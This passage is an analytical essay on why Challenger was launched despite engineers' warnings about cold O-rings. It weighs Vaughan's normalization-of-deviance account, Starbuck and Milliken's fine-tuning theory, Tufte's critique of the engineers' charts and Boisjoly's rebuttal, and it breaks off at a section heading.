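# Why was Challenger launched? The competing explanations of Vaughan, Tufte, Boisjoly and their critics

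## What was decided on the night before the launch?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster motors, advised NASA not to launch Challenger in the cold expected the next morning. Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice. Challenger launched from Kennedy Space Center in Florida on the unusually cold morning of 28 January and broke apart 73 seconds later, after a seal in one of its two booster rockets failed. All seven people aboard died, including Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher who was to give lessons from orbit.

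Why Morton Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation against launching, and why NASA went along, is still disputed. The physical cause of the accident and the order of events are mostly undisputed. The evidence for both comes largely from the inquiry by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former Secretary of State William Rogers.

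### The joint and its seals

At launch, a shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter carrying the crew, a large external tank of liquid fuel, and two solid rocket boosters attached to the sides of the tank. While the boosters burned, the crew had no way to abandon the flight and survive.

Thiokol made the motors in Utah and sent them to Florida by rail, so it had to build each one in segments. Workers at Kennedy stacked four segments to make a motor. The three joints they closed in each booster are called field joints. In each joint, the lower rim of one segment (the tang) slides into a groove on the upper rim of the segment below (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, close the gap between tang and clevis. The primary O-ring is meant to seal the joint, and the secondary is meant to hold if the primary fails. Putty on the inner side keeps the burning gas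 off both.

The O-rings are squeezed at assembly, but gas pressure at ignition completes the seal. The gas pushes on the putty, the putty compresses the air in front of it, and the air drives the primary O-ring across its groove and wedges it into the gap. The pressure also widens the gap, because the thin case walls bulge further than the stiff joint and bend the tang and clevis apart. Thiokol's designers had expected pressure to close the joint, but a 1977 test showed that it opened the joint, an effect engineers call joint rotation.

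The primary O-ring therefore has to seal before the joint opens too far. According to the Commission, the gap at the ring could grow by as much as 0.029 inches, opening fastest 200 to 300 milliseconds after ignition and finishing at about 600. Ideally the ring should seat within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, told the Commission that the joint hardly rotates in the first 170 milliseconds, so the secondary O-ring can still take over if the primary does not seat. If the primary fails later, the secondary may have lost contact with the metal and be unable to act as a backup. For this reason, NASA had stopped classing the two rings as fully redundant in December 1982.

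A ring that has been squashed in its groove for weeks must spring back to follow the gap as it opens. Cold slows this down, and the Commission found that the ring springs back five times faster at 75°F than at 30°F. Cold also hardens the rubber. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal engineers, compared this to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. If the ring stays flattened against every wall of its groove, the gas has no room to get behind it and push.

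How much cold affects the seal depends on how tightly the joint fits. In small-scale tests during the investigation, the rings did not seal at 25°F when the initial gap was 0.004 inches, which was probably the gap in the joint that failed. With that gap, they had to be at 55°F to seal consistently without letting gas past. With a gap of 0.020 inches, they mostly sealed even at 25°F. These results, which nobody had on the night of 27 January, led the Commission to blame a faulty design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, dimensions, the reuse of the segments and the behaviour of the putty.

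Engineers did have evidence of damage from earlier flights, on boosters recovered from the sea. They distinguished erosion, in which hot gas removes material from an O-ring, from blow-by, in which hot gas gets past a ring before it seals and leaves soot behind it. They had first found erosion in November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, and NASA had continued to fly the shuttle.

Joint temperature, which matters for the argument that night, is the calculated temperature of the O-ring at launch. It can differ considerably from the air temperature because steel that has cooled overnight warms slowly. At Challenger's launch, the air was at 36°F and the coldest part of the failed joint was at about 28°F, give or take five degrees. The coldest earlier flight, 51-C in January 1985, had a joint temperature of 53°F.

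### Who answered to whom

NASA had chosen Thiokol as the contractor in 1973, mainly on cost, for work that the Commission estimated at $800 million. Thiokol's customer was Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, the NASA centre responsible for the shuttle's propulsion. Mulloy worked for Marshall, as did his superior Stanley Reinartz and George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering. Kennedy Space Center assembled and launched the vehicle. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston, ranked above Marshall in the launch chain, and Jesse Moore at NASA headquarters ranked above Aldrich.

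Before each launch, these people took part in the Flight Readiness Review, which had four levels. At Level IV, contractors certified in writing that their hardware was fit to fly. Project managers at the NASA centres reviewed that certification at Level III, Aldrich's office did so at Level II, and Moore chaired the final review at Level I, about two weeks before launch. Throughout, the contractor had to show that its hardware was ready. Reviewers at the upper levels depended heavily on what those below them judged worth reporting, and nobody discussed the booster joints at the Level I review for flight 51-L, Challenger's last, on 15 January.

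After that review, a Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch. NASA encouraged everyone to report new problems until launch, so a late worry about the weather could reach the top managers.

### 27 and 28 January

At 12:36 p.m. on Monday 27 January, NASA postponed the launch until 9:38 the next morning because of crosswinds at the emergency runway. Forecasters expected clear skies and overnight temperatures in the low twenties. When the Mission Management Team met at 2 p.m., its members discussed frozen pipes and water trays on the launch pad but did not mention O-rings.

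The question had already come up elsewhere, and NASA raised it first. At about 1 p.m. Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project at Marshall, asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company was concerned about the cold. The question went to Utah, where Robert Ebeling called a meeting of engineers, including Boisjoly. They were alarmed. Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, who obtained a fuller forecast, which gave a low of about 22°F near dawn and 26°F at launch time. McDonald told the Commission that he had asked Utah for charts and a recommended launch temperature, and had insisted that engineering, not program management, make the decision.

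A short first call at 5:45 p.m. left people with different impressions. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy at Marshall, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while Reinartz thought it had only raised questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested warning Aldrich, but Reinartz did not, and he later confirmed to the Commission that it had been his own decision to keep the matter from Level II.

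The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida by voice alone. Thiokol faxed its charts, some typed and some handwritten, to the other two sites, and the pages with the conclusions arrived after the discussion had started. The usual count is 13 charts, though Hardy remembered "some 14". They covered earlier O-ring damage and how cold might affect the timing of the seal. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended against launching with a joint temperature below 53°F. This was the lowest temperature at which the joint had flown, and the engineers had not calculated that the seal would fail below it.

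Mulloy and Hardy disputed the reasoning, but Hardy said he would not recommend launching against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the booster program, said he could not support a launch, based on his engineers' recommendation. Thiokol's position would probably have been enough to stop the launch if the company had kept to it.

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. The caucus lasted about thirty minutes, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation during it. Kilminster came back at 11 p.m. and read out a rationale for launching, which was that the effects of cold were a concern but the data were inconclusive. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, one of the engineers in the Utah room, says in Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) that he still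 regrets not telling NASA there was a dissenting view.

Marshall's managers knew of dissent despite the silence on the line. McDonald, who was with Mulloy and Reinartz in Florida, had argued for delay during the caucus and did so again after the call ended. Kilminster faxed the signed recommendation shortly before midnight. Around the same time, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which were in heavy seas, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy's explanation was that the matter belonged to Level III and that Level III had resolved it.

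By morning, ice covered much of the launch pad. Rockwell, the orbiter's manufacturer, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch, though the Commission later judged its wording ambiguous. Aldrich allowed extra time for the ice to melt, and the ice did not contribute to the accident. An earlier equipment fault had also delayed the launch, and Challenger left the pad two hours late, at 11:38 a.m.

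Cameras recorded the first puff of smoke from a joint on the right-hand booster 0.678 seconds after ignition, and the smoke stopped within about two seconds. Either the leak continued unseen, or debris from the burning propellant plugged it until high winds shook the debris loose. A flame appeared at 58.788 seconds and soon reached the external tank. The tank failed, and the vehicle broke up at 73 seconds without any alarm having sounded in the cockpit. According to CBS News, aerodynamic forces broke up the orbiter, and the crew cabin separated and fell into the ocean.

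### The Commission's verdict and the popular story

The Commission's report, delivered on 6 June 1986, named the failed seal as the cause of the accident and the "flawed" decision to launch as a contributing cause. Its findings on the decision support different explanations, and later writers have drawn different conclusions from them.

Most of the Commission's findings concern communication. Moore and Aldrich did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. They also did not know that Marshall had placed a formal constraint on launches in July 1985, after damage to a secondary O-ring in another booster joint, or that Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. The Commission was troubled by Marshall's apparent habit of trying to settle serious problems internally, and thought it highly unlikely that officials with all the facts would have launched. The launch director, Gene Thomas,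 testified that he would certainly have stopped. His claim is plausible, but he made it after the accident, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done that morning.

Finally, the Commission concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at Marshall's urging and against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer."

That finding is close to the story most people know, in which managers under schedule pressure knowingly risked seven lives. There was evidence of pressure. NASA had postponed the flight three times and scrubbed it once, and was trying to show that the shuttle could fly regularly. Michigan Public reports that Thiokol's contract was up for renewal in 1986 and carried a $10 million penalty for a launch delay caused by the boosters. Vaughan later called the kind of manager in this story an "amoral calculator", someone who knowingly breaks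 rules and risks lives to meet a goal.

The Commission found that nobody had described the danger to Moore and Aldrich, so they cannot have knowingly accepted it. If anyone gambled, it was the managers at Marshall and Thiokol, and whether they did depends on what they believed about the joint when the call ended. *Power to Explore*, Marshall's own history of the centre, complains that early books on the accident treated the events as near-crimes, and that the Commission dismissed the Marshall staff's account that they had studied the joint, thought it safe and told their superiors so. An institution's account of its own disaster needs some discounting. Still, a sincere error would leave much the same record of meetings and phone calls as a knowing gamble, so the chronology alone does not settle which it was.

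The main explanations disagree about why the launch went ahead. The sociologist Diane Vaughan sees it as a mistake by people who followed the rules, after years in which engineers and managers had come to see O-ring damage as normal. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, who study organisations, argue that repeated success encouraged NASA and Thiokol to reduce their safety margins step by step until something failed. Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, blames the engineers' charts. He thinks they hid the link between cold and damage, and that showing it would have stopped the launch. Boisjoly maintained that the engineers had made their case and that managers, under pressure from their customer, overrode it. Some later critics of Vaughan go further and argue that those managers understood the risk better than she allows.

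## Did repeated success make a known fault seem acceptable?

Diane Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. She had studied companies that broke the law under competitive pressure, and the Commission's report made it look as though NASA, a public agency, had done the same. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she compared the three most controversial rule violations alleged by the Commission with NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of the project, she concluded that all three actions had complied, and she abandoned her hypothesis.

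Vaughan then asked why people at NASA had thought these actions normal, and traced their decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards. Her research became a 500-page book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of those interviewees had never testified to the Commission. She also interviewed engineers and managers herself, but left the five key NASA managers until 1992, when she knew the records well enough to ask them new questions.

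Vaughan's best evidence is the paperwork written before the accident, when nobody had a disaster to explain. She also sent the manuscript to her interviewees, and only Boisjoly disputed her interpretation, but their approval is weaker evidence because her account clears most of them of wrongdoing.

### How damage became acceptable

Vaughan found that engineers and managers repeated the same five steps. They identified damage as a sign of danger, formally recognised that the risk had risen, analysed the damage, reclassified it as an acceptable risk, and flew again. If the flight succeeded, the amount of damage they had accepted became a precedent for the next decision. She calls this the normalization of deviance.

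The flight of February 1984 came back with erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, where the nozzle attaches to the motor. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Thiokol's engineers thought that hot gas was reaching the O-rings in narrow jets, through holes in the putty. They calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held the pressure, a margin of about 5%. Marshall therefore recorded that erosion might happen again but was no reason to delay a launch, and NASA officials agreed in the top-level review. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

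NASA was also making the erosion more frequent. Workers checked each assembled joint by pumping air between its two rings. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a faulty ring, so NASA raised the pressure, reaching 200 pounds per square inch in the field joints with the February 1984 flight. The stronger blast also blew more holes in the putty. Engineers had found only one damaged field joint in the first nine flights, but after the change more than half the missions had erosion or blow-by in a field joint. In the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 88% as NASA raised the pressure in stages. Russell and Mulloy told the Commission that they had understood the connection, and they accepted more erosion in return for a test they could trust.

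In June 1985, Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that the primary O-ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the secondary O-ring had eroded too. Mulloy explained that the maximum only applied to a ring that sealed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint as well. He replied that a leak check at the old, lower pressure had missed a bad ring, and that the higher pressure would catch the next one. The engineers had again found a local cause and remedy, and the shuttle kept flying.

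### Vaughan's three causes

Vaughan explains this pattern by three causes, none sufficient alone. One is the "production of culture", the way the people working on the boosters built up a shared belief that the joint was safe enough. Vaughan argues in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that what looks in hindsight like a clear warning reached them as a weak, mixed or routine signal. Damage was a weak signal when its cause seemed unlikely to recur, a mixed signal when several clean flights followed it, and a routine signal when it kept coming back.

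She also writes there that most launches had no booster anomalies. That is true of the field joints, but if one counts the nozzle and igniter joints too, the Commission's table lists erosion, blow-by or heating on 12 of the 15 flights from February 1984 to early January 1986. This exposes a weakness in the theory, because if rare damage is a weak signal and frequent damage is a routine one, almost any history could explain why people felt safe. The theory is more convincing as a description of how these engineers reasoned, which the documents record, than as a general law.

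Vaughan uses "culture of production" to mean the wider expectations that engineers and managers brought to the work. Engineers learn to accept limited budgets, deadlines and designs that are good enough. Congress had backed the shuttle as a vehicle that would largely pay for itself, so NASA added a great deal of procedure and a concern for cost and schedule to the technical rigour of the Apollo years. Vaughan argues that schedule pressure shaped what people thought was reasonable before they consciously weighed anything. One booster manager told her that he had spent more time on the parachutes than on the joints because losing a booster at sea was expensive, whereas on the joints "we were just eroding O-rings."

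Vaughan uses the remaining cause, "structural secrecy", to explain why nobody outside the group stepped in. Large organisations divide up knowledge, and NASA's reviews condensed it at every level, from thick packages of charts and day-long arguments to two pages and ten minutes. After 51-C, the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed analysis yet and for the first time named low temperature as a factor. Nobody mentioned cold at the top-level review two weeks later. The only reference to the damage described it as acceptable because of "limited exposure time and redundancy", although NASA no longer classed the joint as fully redundant.

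In August 1985, managers from Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on every earlier case of seal erosion. They called the weak secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but still advised that it was safe to fly. This is consistent with Vaughan's account, because she thinks the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was, not that it existed. But better reporting alone might have changed little, because the people writing the reports believed the joint was safe.

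Slater and Pomeroy (2024), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, complain that labels such as "normalization of deviance" reduce an accident to one neat idea and leave out much of the context. This is a fair criticism of how people use the phrase, but Vaughan's book combines three causes and gives hundreds of pages of context. Slater and Pomeroy instead trace seven linked functions, from government funding to launch operations. In their account, Marshall approves the launch without being presented directly with the engineers' concerns. That is hard to reconcile with the teleconference, where Marshall's managers heard those concerns at length.

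### Did NASA follow its own rules?

Vaughan's case for mistake over misconduct leans heavily on her finding that nobody broke the rules. The record gives her only partial support.

NASA rated parts by what would happen if they failed. In November 1980 it rated the booster joint 1R, which meant that total failure could destroy the shuttle but there was a backup. The same entry carried a warning that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40% of its maximum pressure. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, had been arguing since the late 1970s that joint rotation disabled the backup, a secondary O-ring. Marshall's management accepted this after tests in 1982 and removed the R that December. The joint no longer met a program rule that shuttle systems must be able to survive a failure, so headquarters waived the rule for it on 28 March 1983, a week before the next flight. Aldrich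 and a colleague said NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied any connection.

Many of the people responsible still believed in the backup. Mulloy, Hardy and Lovingood thought the secondary seal would work in all but the worst-fitting joints, and staff at Marshall and Thiokol kept writing 1R in documents long after the change. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle program manager, told the Commission he had assumed there would be two working seals most of the time. Rogers said this sounded "almost contradictory". All this is good evidence for Vaughan's view that the belief was sincere. It also suggests that the formal rating did little to change people's minds.

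Vaughan's reading of the launch constraint is harder to defend. Mulloy imposed the constraint because the nozzle seal had failed, and then kept waiving it. Members of the Commission took the waivers to mean that he had ignored it. Vaughan replies that a constraint at NASA exists to guarantee an extra review, and that a waiver is a signed record that the review has taken place. Mulloy had similarly said that the constraint obliged him to show at each Flight Readiness Review that the latest damage was within past experience.

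Marshall's written definition of a launch constraint set a much stricter test than showing that the damage was familiar. A problem this serious remained a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, and it apparently never reported this one.

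The procedure then failed on Challenger's own flight. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the erosion problem, which would have ended the flight-by-flight reviews. Mulloy and Wear testified that they had rejected the request, but that staff had wrongly recorded the problem as closed. As a result, Mulloy said, it did not come up as an open constraint in Challenger's readiness review, and nobody signed for it. Russell, who had written the internal memo proposing closure while he was still working on a fix, told Rogers he wrote it because he was asked to.

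Vaughan therefore goes too far when she writes that no rules were violated. A missed report and a clerical error weaken her argument that people were innocent because they followed the rules, though they don't prove that anyone gambled with lives.

She also accuses the Commission of misreporting a 1977 document by Ray. She says it had him calling the joint design unacceptable, when he had written that making "no change" to it was unacceptable and had listed ways to improve it. But the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint quotes him correctly. He also wrote a memo in 1979, which his superior signed, calling Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". Vaughan's better point, which fits her theory well, is that after years of objecting Ray got part of what he wanted and came to regard the boosters as an acceptable risk. NASA had fitted larger O-rings and thicker shims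 to tighten the joint, and he had joined the team that carried out the improvements on his list. The redesign of the tang, which he had called the best long-term fix, had still not happened when Challenger flew.

### Feynman's objection

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, thought the reasoning was unsound even if the rules allowed it. He compared it to Russian roulette, because NASA kept flying on the grounds that it had got away with the erosion the time before. He also rejected the idea that a partly eroded ring had a margin of safety. Mulloy had told the Commission that the joint could tolerate about two and a half times the worst erosion yet seen in a field joint. Feynman answered that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, he argued, the design has failed, and the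 crack doesn't show that the bridge is three times as strong as it needs to be.

Vaughan replies that Feynman misunderstood the paperwork. He was astonished to find "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but she found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle. She also found a NASA document from before the first launch that explained them. *The Acceptable Risk Process* said that the shuttle was experimental, that some danger would remain after every precaution, and that engineers had to decide before each flight whether they could accept it. She similarly reads "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's July 1985 memo as the standard name for a category of failure that covered more than 700 parts. She rejects the comparison to roulette because, in her view, engineering analysis and the success of later flights had convinced people that the joint was safe.

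This answers a charge of recklessness, but it does not show that the inference was sound. A properly completed risk assessment can still contain a bad argument. Vaughan lists the success of later flights among the things that convinced people, and Feynman said they should not have relied on that success.

Simple arithmetic supports him. NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. If the true chance had been 1 in 20 and each flight was independent, the probability of 24 successes in a row, the shuttle's record before the Challenger accident, would have been 0.95 to the 24th power, or about 29%. With a 1 in 100 chance of failure it would have been about 79%, and with 1 in 100,000 almost 100%. A perfect record over 24 flights therefore does little to distinguish a fairly dangerous vehicle from an extraordinarily safe one. Supporting NASA's figure from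 flights alone, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take roughly 300,000 launches without a loss.

NASA could have defended such a figure with a thorough analysis of the parts instead of a count of successful flights. But the recovered boosters kept showing that its analysis of this part was incomplete, and counting successes treated a flight with a badly eroded O-ring the same as a flight with a clean one.

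### Fine-tuning

In Vaughan's account, success reassures people. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that it also leads them to make the system less safe. Past successes and gradual familiarity change how likely decision-makers think future success is. Meanwhile, engineers and managers, who have different responsibilities and partly conflicting goals, keep adjusting the system based on experience. These adjustments, which Starbuck and Milliken call fine-tuning, lower the real probability of success and continue until something fails badly.

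How much people should learn from a success depends on what happens afterwards. If the odds of success are fixed and known, as with a fair coin, a success gives no reason for more confidence. If they are fixed but unknown, each success is a little evidence that they are good, so some extra confidence is reasonable. But people who feel more confident may fly more often, drop a precaution or spend the money elsewhere. These changes can make the odds worse even as confidence grows, and the old record no longer describes the system they are flying.

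Each cut to a safety margin can be sensible at the time. Engineers add the margin because they do not know exactly what a part will have to withstand. After a run of good flights it looks like waste, and a manager who has to control costs has good reason to question it. But a good flight shows only that the margin was big enough that day. Unless someone measures how much was left, an accident may be the first clear sign that the margin has been cut too far.

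The two theories differ on what people knew. People who are fine-tuning know they are giving up some margin but misjudge how much remains. In Vaughan's account, the group's idea of a normal flight changes, so its members think they are still within the margin. She also sees a smaller divide between engineers and managers than Starbuck and Milliken do. The same engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared the earlier charts that justified flying. According to Vaughan, of the 15 working engineers who took part in the teleconference, the Commission called only the seven who opposed the launch to testify.

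Fine-tuning best fits the growth of the launch schedule. NASA flew twice in 1981 and nine times in 1985, and a booster manager told Vaughan that by the end the system was about to collapse under its own procedures. NASA also made a deliberate trade-off when it raised the leak-check pressure, although it did so to be surer of the seal and not to save money. Fine-tuning fits the original joint design less well. Thiokol and NASA chose that design partly because it made assembly easier, but this was before the shuttle had flown, so repeated success cannot explain the choice.

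The history of erosion fits Vaughan's explanation better. The damage appeared unexpectedly, and engineers worked out afterwards how much of it the joint could withstand. Nobody decided to let the O-rings burn to save money or carry more cargo. When a commissioner suggested to Mulloy that NASA had loosened its criteria for flying as the erosion increased, he agreed that this was true of the nozzle joint that had failed to seal. Engineers wrote down a number at each step, so the shift did not go unnoticed, but they seem to have missed, or failed to act on, the overall trend.

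Neither theory fits the last months of 1985 as neatly. Several of the engineers closest to the joint were becoming more alarmed, so repeated success had not simply dulled everyone's sense of danger. In August Thiokol set up a task force on the seals and sent NASA 43 possible designs for the field joint. In October Ebeling opened a report to McDonald with the word "HELP!" and complained that the task force faced constant delays. He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem, and he said so to other members of the task force. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

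## Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

On 27 January the engineers finally presented their worries, in 13 charts, to people who could stop a launch. Tufte (1997), in *Visual and Statistical Thinking*, argues that those charts hid the evidence that would have won the argument. The booklet, a reprinted chapter of his book *Visual Explanations*, contrasts the engineers with John Snow, whose study of the 1854 London cholera outbreak Tufte treats as a model of causal reasoning.

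### What the charts left out

In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly goes through the charts in order. Several groups of engineers had less than an hour to prepare them. By his count there were 14, including the title page. The first charts after the title page were a table of past O-ring damage, two charts on how the joint seals and how cold might delay sealing, and a drawing of the joint. The next ones covered blackened grease on earlier flights; the hardness, springiness and squeeze of the rings; and a laboratory test with cold gas. The last ones gave a short table of O-ring temperatures, the conclusions and the recommendation.

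Tufte thinks the engineers had the right theory but failed to display it. They blamed cold for the damage, but none of their charts compared damage with temperature across the flights. They gave O-ring temperatures for only two of the 24 flights, leaving out five flights with erosion and 17 without. Tufte regards the undamaged flights as essential, because we can tell whether cold goes with damage only if we know how often warm flights came back undamaged.

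Frederick Lighthall found, in a 1991 study that Tufte cites, that six of the 13 charts had no tabulated data on O-ring temperature or damage. Six more had data on one or the other but did not relate the two. The chart that did relate them was probably the one comparing blackened grease on 51-C, at 53°F, and 61-A, at 75°F. The pairing was unfortunate because hot gas had passed a field-joint O-ring, known as blow-by, on both flights. Someone on the call pointed out that blow-by had happened in warm weather too, a comparison Tufte calls "rhetorically devastating".

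Other charts also helped the case for launching. One listed a test at 30°F in which an O-ring had not leaked. Boisjoly says managers took this as proof that the joint would seal at that temperature, although the test ring sat in a solid block of metal that could not open as a real joint does. Even the conclusions chart listed four motors that had been fired on the ground with O-rings at 47 to 52°F and had shown no blow-by.

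Tufte would have replaced all this with one scatterplot, which plots a damage index against the temperature of the field joints at launch. The index adds up each flight's incidents of erosion, heating and blow-by, weighted by severity. 51-C scores 11 and 61-A scores 4, so the two flights no longer look alike. The undamaged flights lie along the bottom, towards the warm end. A band at 26 to 29°F marks the forecast for Challenger, far to the left of every point. With such a chart, Tufte writes, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

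### Did the engineers have the temperatures?

Wade Robison, who taught ethics at the Rochester Institute of Technology, replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002), a paper he wrote with Boisjoly and two engineering students. Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, although they conceded that the engineers' presentation had flaws. They objected that the engineers did not have Tufte's data, that Tufte plotted the wrong effect, and that he confused air temperature with O-ring temperature.

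According to the paper, the engineers knew the O-ring temperatures of only two flights, 51-C and 61-A. Boisjoly had included launch temperatures in a data request in September 1985, but he received none of the data. Air temperatures alone would not have been enough. When 51-C launched after days of cold, the air had reached 64°F but the O-rings were still at 53°F, so a hurried chart of air temperatures would have shown the most important point as 11 degrees too warm.

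The evidence for the request comes mainly from Boisjoly. *Challenger O-Ring Data Analysis* (Wujek, 1995) cites him as saying in 1993 that the data were not available before the accident. But in 1986 he told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he and Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, had been trying since October to get "resilience data", measurements of how well the rings spring back. He did not mention launch temperatures in that answer. He may have asked for both, but his 1986 testimony does not confirm the 1993 claim.

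Thiokol could probably have assembled the temperatures in a few weeks. Its engineers had already calculated them for two flights, four ground tests and the coming launch, and less than five months after the accident the Commission published a figure for every flight. In February 1985, Thiokol had also named cold as a factor. Robison and colleagues say that calculating the remaining temperatures would have wasted time while nobody thought temperature relevant, but this is hard to reconcile with Thompson's tests of cold O-rings early that year.

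In *The Challenger*, the software designer Bruce Tognazzini defends Tufte on this point. He argues that anyone who had tried to draw the scatterplot would have noticed the missing temperatures and might have found them long before the teleconference. This argument is fairer to the engineers than Tufte's, because it faults months of analysis rather than one rushed evening. Tognazzini is less reliable on what people saw that night, since he describes charts with rows of little rockets that do not appear in Boisjoly's list.

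Errors in Robison and colleagues' reply show how a full table would have helped the engineers. In their history of the joint, they count nine successful launches between the erosion of November 1981 and the damage of August 1984. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident lists field-joint damage on two flights in that gap, in February and April 1984, with joint temperatures of 57°F and 63°F. Robison and colleagues therefore omit damage on two of the four coldest flights before the accident. They also assign the nozzle O-ring that eroded by 0.171 inches to 61-A in October 1985, but it came from a flight that April. The Commission's table is the safer source for damage figures.

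### Blow-by or total damage?

Boisjoly was more afraid that a cold O-ring would not seal at all than that a sealed one would slowly burn away. Gas rushing past an unsealed ring removes rubber much faster than a jet striking a sealed one, and it can reach the secondary O-ring while the joint is opening. Robison and colleagues therefore think the vertical axis should have shown blow-by, and they accuse Tufte of confusing blow-by with the soot it leaves.

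The recovered boosters supported this fear. On 51-C, grease behind the primary O-ring was jet black over an arc of 80 degrees in one field joint and 110 degrees in another. On 61-A it was light grey over 30 to 40 degrees. The engineers took the darker and longer marks to mean that more gas had passed. Chemical analysis of the 51-C residue found products of both the putty and the O-ring.

A chart of blow-by alone would have been weak evidence. The Commission's table records field-joint blow-by on only two flights before Challenger, 51-C at 53°F and 61-A at 75°F, and in two joints on each. A simple count would have shown no difference between those flights, and no blow-by at 57°F, 58°F or 63°F. Only the colour and extent of the soot differed. Tufte's index counts blow-by, erosion and heating, so it also shows damage on the other cold flights. He may have misunderstood what the engineers feared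 most, but his index would have given them more evidence.

Thompson's plate test gave a physical reason to expect trouble in the cold. In early 1985 he compressed an O-ring by 0.040 inches in a groove between two metal plates, brought the assembly to a set temperature, and pulled the plates 0.030 inches apart, a little more slowly than a real joint opens. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, several times longer than the joint takes to open. At 50°F it still had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

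That was strong evidence that cold slowed the ring, as the engineers' theory held, but it did not establish a temperature below which a joint would fail. Shuttles had flown at around 75°F without losing a joint, presumably because gas pressure pushed the ring into place, and the plate test had no gas.

Thiokol also tested motors by strapping them on their side and firing them on the ground. These static firings seemed to show that the O-rings could hold below 53°F. Tufte dismisses them as not directly relevant to a launch. Robison and colleagues reply that a static firing strains the joints more than a flight does, because the motor bounces and sags out of round for the whole two-minute burn. They conclude that the firings were real evidence.

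If so, the firings helped the case for launching. But Boisjoly's earlier account gives a good reason to discount them. Workers had repaired holes in the putty before those firings, so the putty kept hot gas off the rings, and Thiokol learned only in 1985 that stacking a motor upright could make such holes too. The engineers' charts mentioned "putty packing" only in a single line, beneath a result that seemed to contradict their advice. On this point, Boisjoly's earlier account supports Tufte better than the paper he later co-wrote does.

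### Air or joint temperature?

Robison and colleagues are probably wrong to say that all of Tufte's figures except 53°F and 75°F are air temperatures rather than O-ring temperatures. They give no source for this. The Commission's flight table lists a "Joint Temp" for every flight, including the same 53°F and 75°F. Tufte labels his axis the same way, and his numbers appear to come from the same series.

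Tufte does seem to mix air and O-ring temperatures in the band for Challenger. Thiokol's chart predicted air at 26°F and O-rings at 27 to 29°F, depending on the wind, and Tufte's band runs from 26 to 29°F. The one-degree error makes no difference, because the coldest earlier flight was 24 degrees warmer than the top of the band.

### An argument from experience

Tufte assumes that the engineers were trying to prove that damage rises as temperature falls. Robison and colleagues say the engineers were arguing only that the shuttle shouldn't fly so far outside the conditions in which the joint had worked. The engineers would have preferred to stop all flights until they understood the blow-by. But NASA had decided in August 1985 to keep flying while Thiokol worked on a redesign, and the engineers felt unable to reopen the question. They therefore set the minimum at 53°F, the temperature for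 flight 51-C.

Mulloy's testimony supports this reading. He told the Commission that Thiokol had advised against moving "outside of that experience base", so he had understood the advice, whatever the faults of the charts. Staying within past experience is also a sensible rule for a part that nobody fully understands. The rule does not require a proven trend, and a warm flight with blow-by does not refute it. If anything, blow-by at 75°F was further evidence that the joint was unreliable.

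But the engineers went beyond the modest argument and made a claim about cause. Boisjoly told the meeting that 51-C's heavier blow-by showed that temperature was a factor. When NASA's managers asked him to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and knew only that the launch was "away from goodness" in the existing data. Robison and colleagues concede that two flights are a poor basis for a trend. Including the missing flights would have helped with this part of the argument.

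### What the flight record could support

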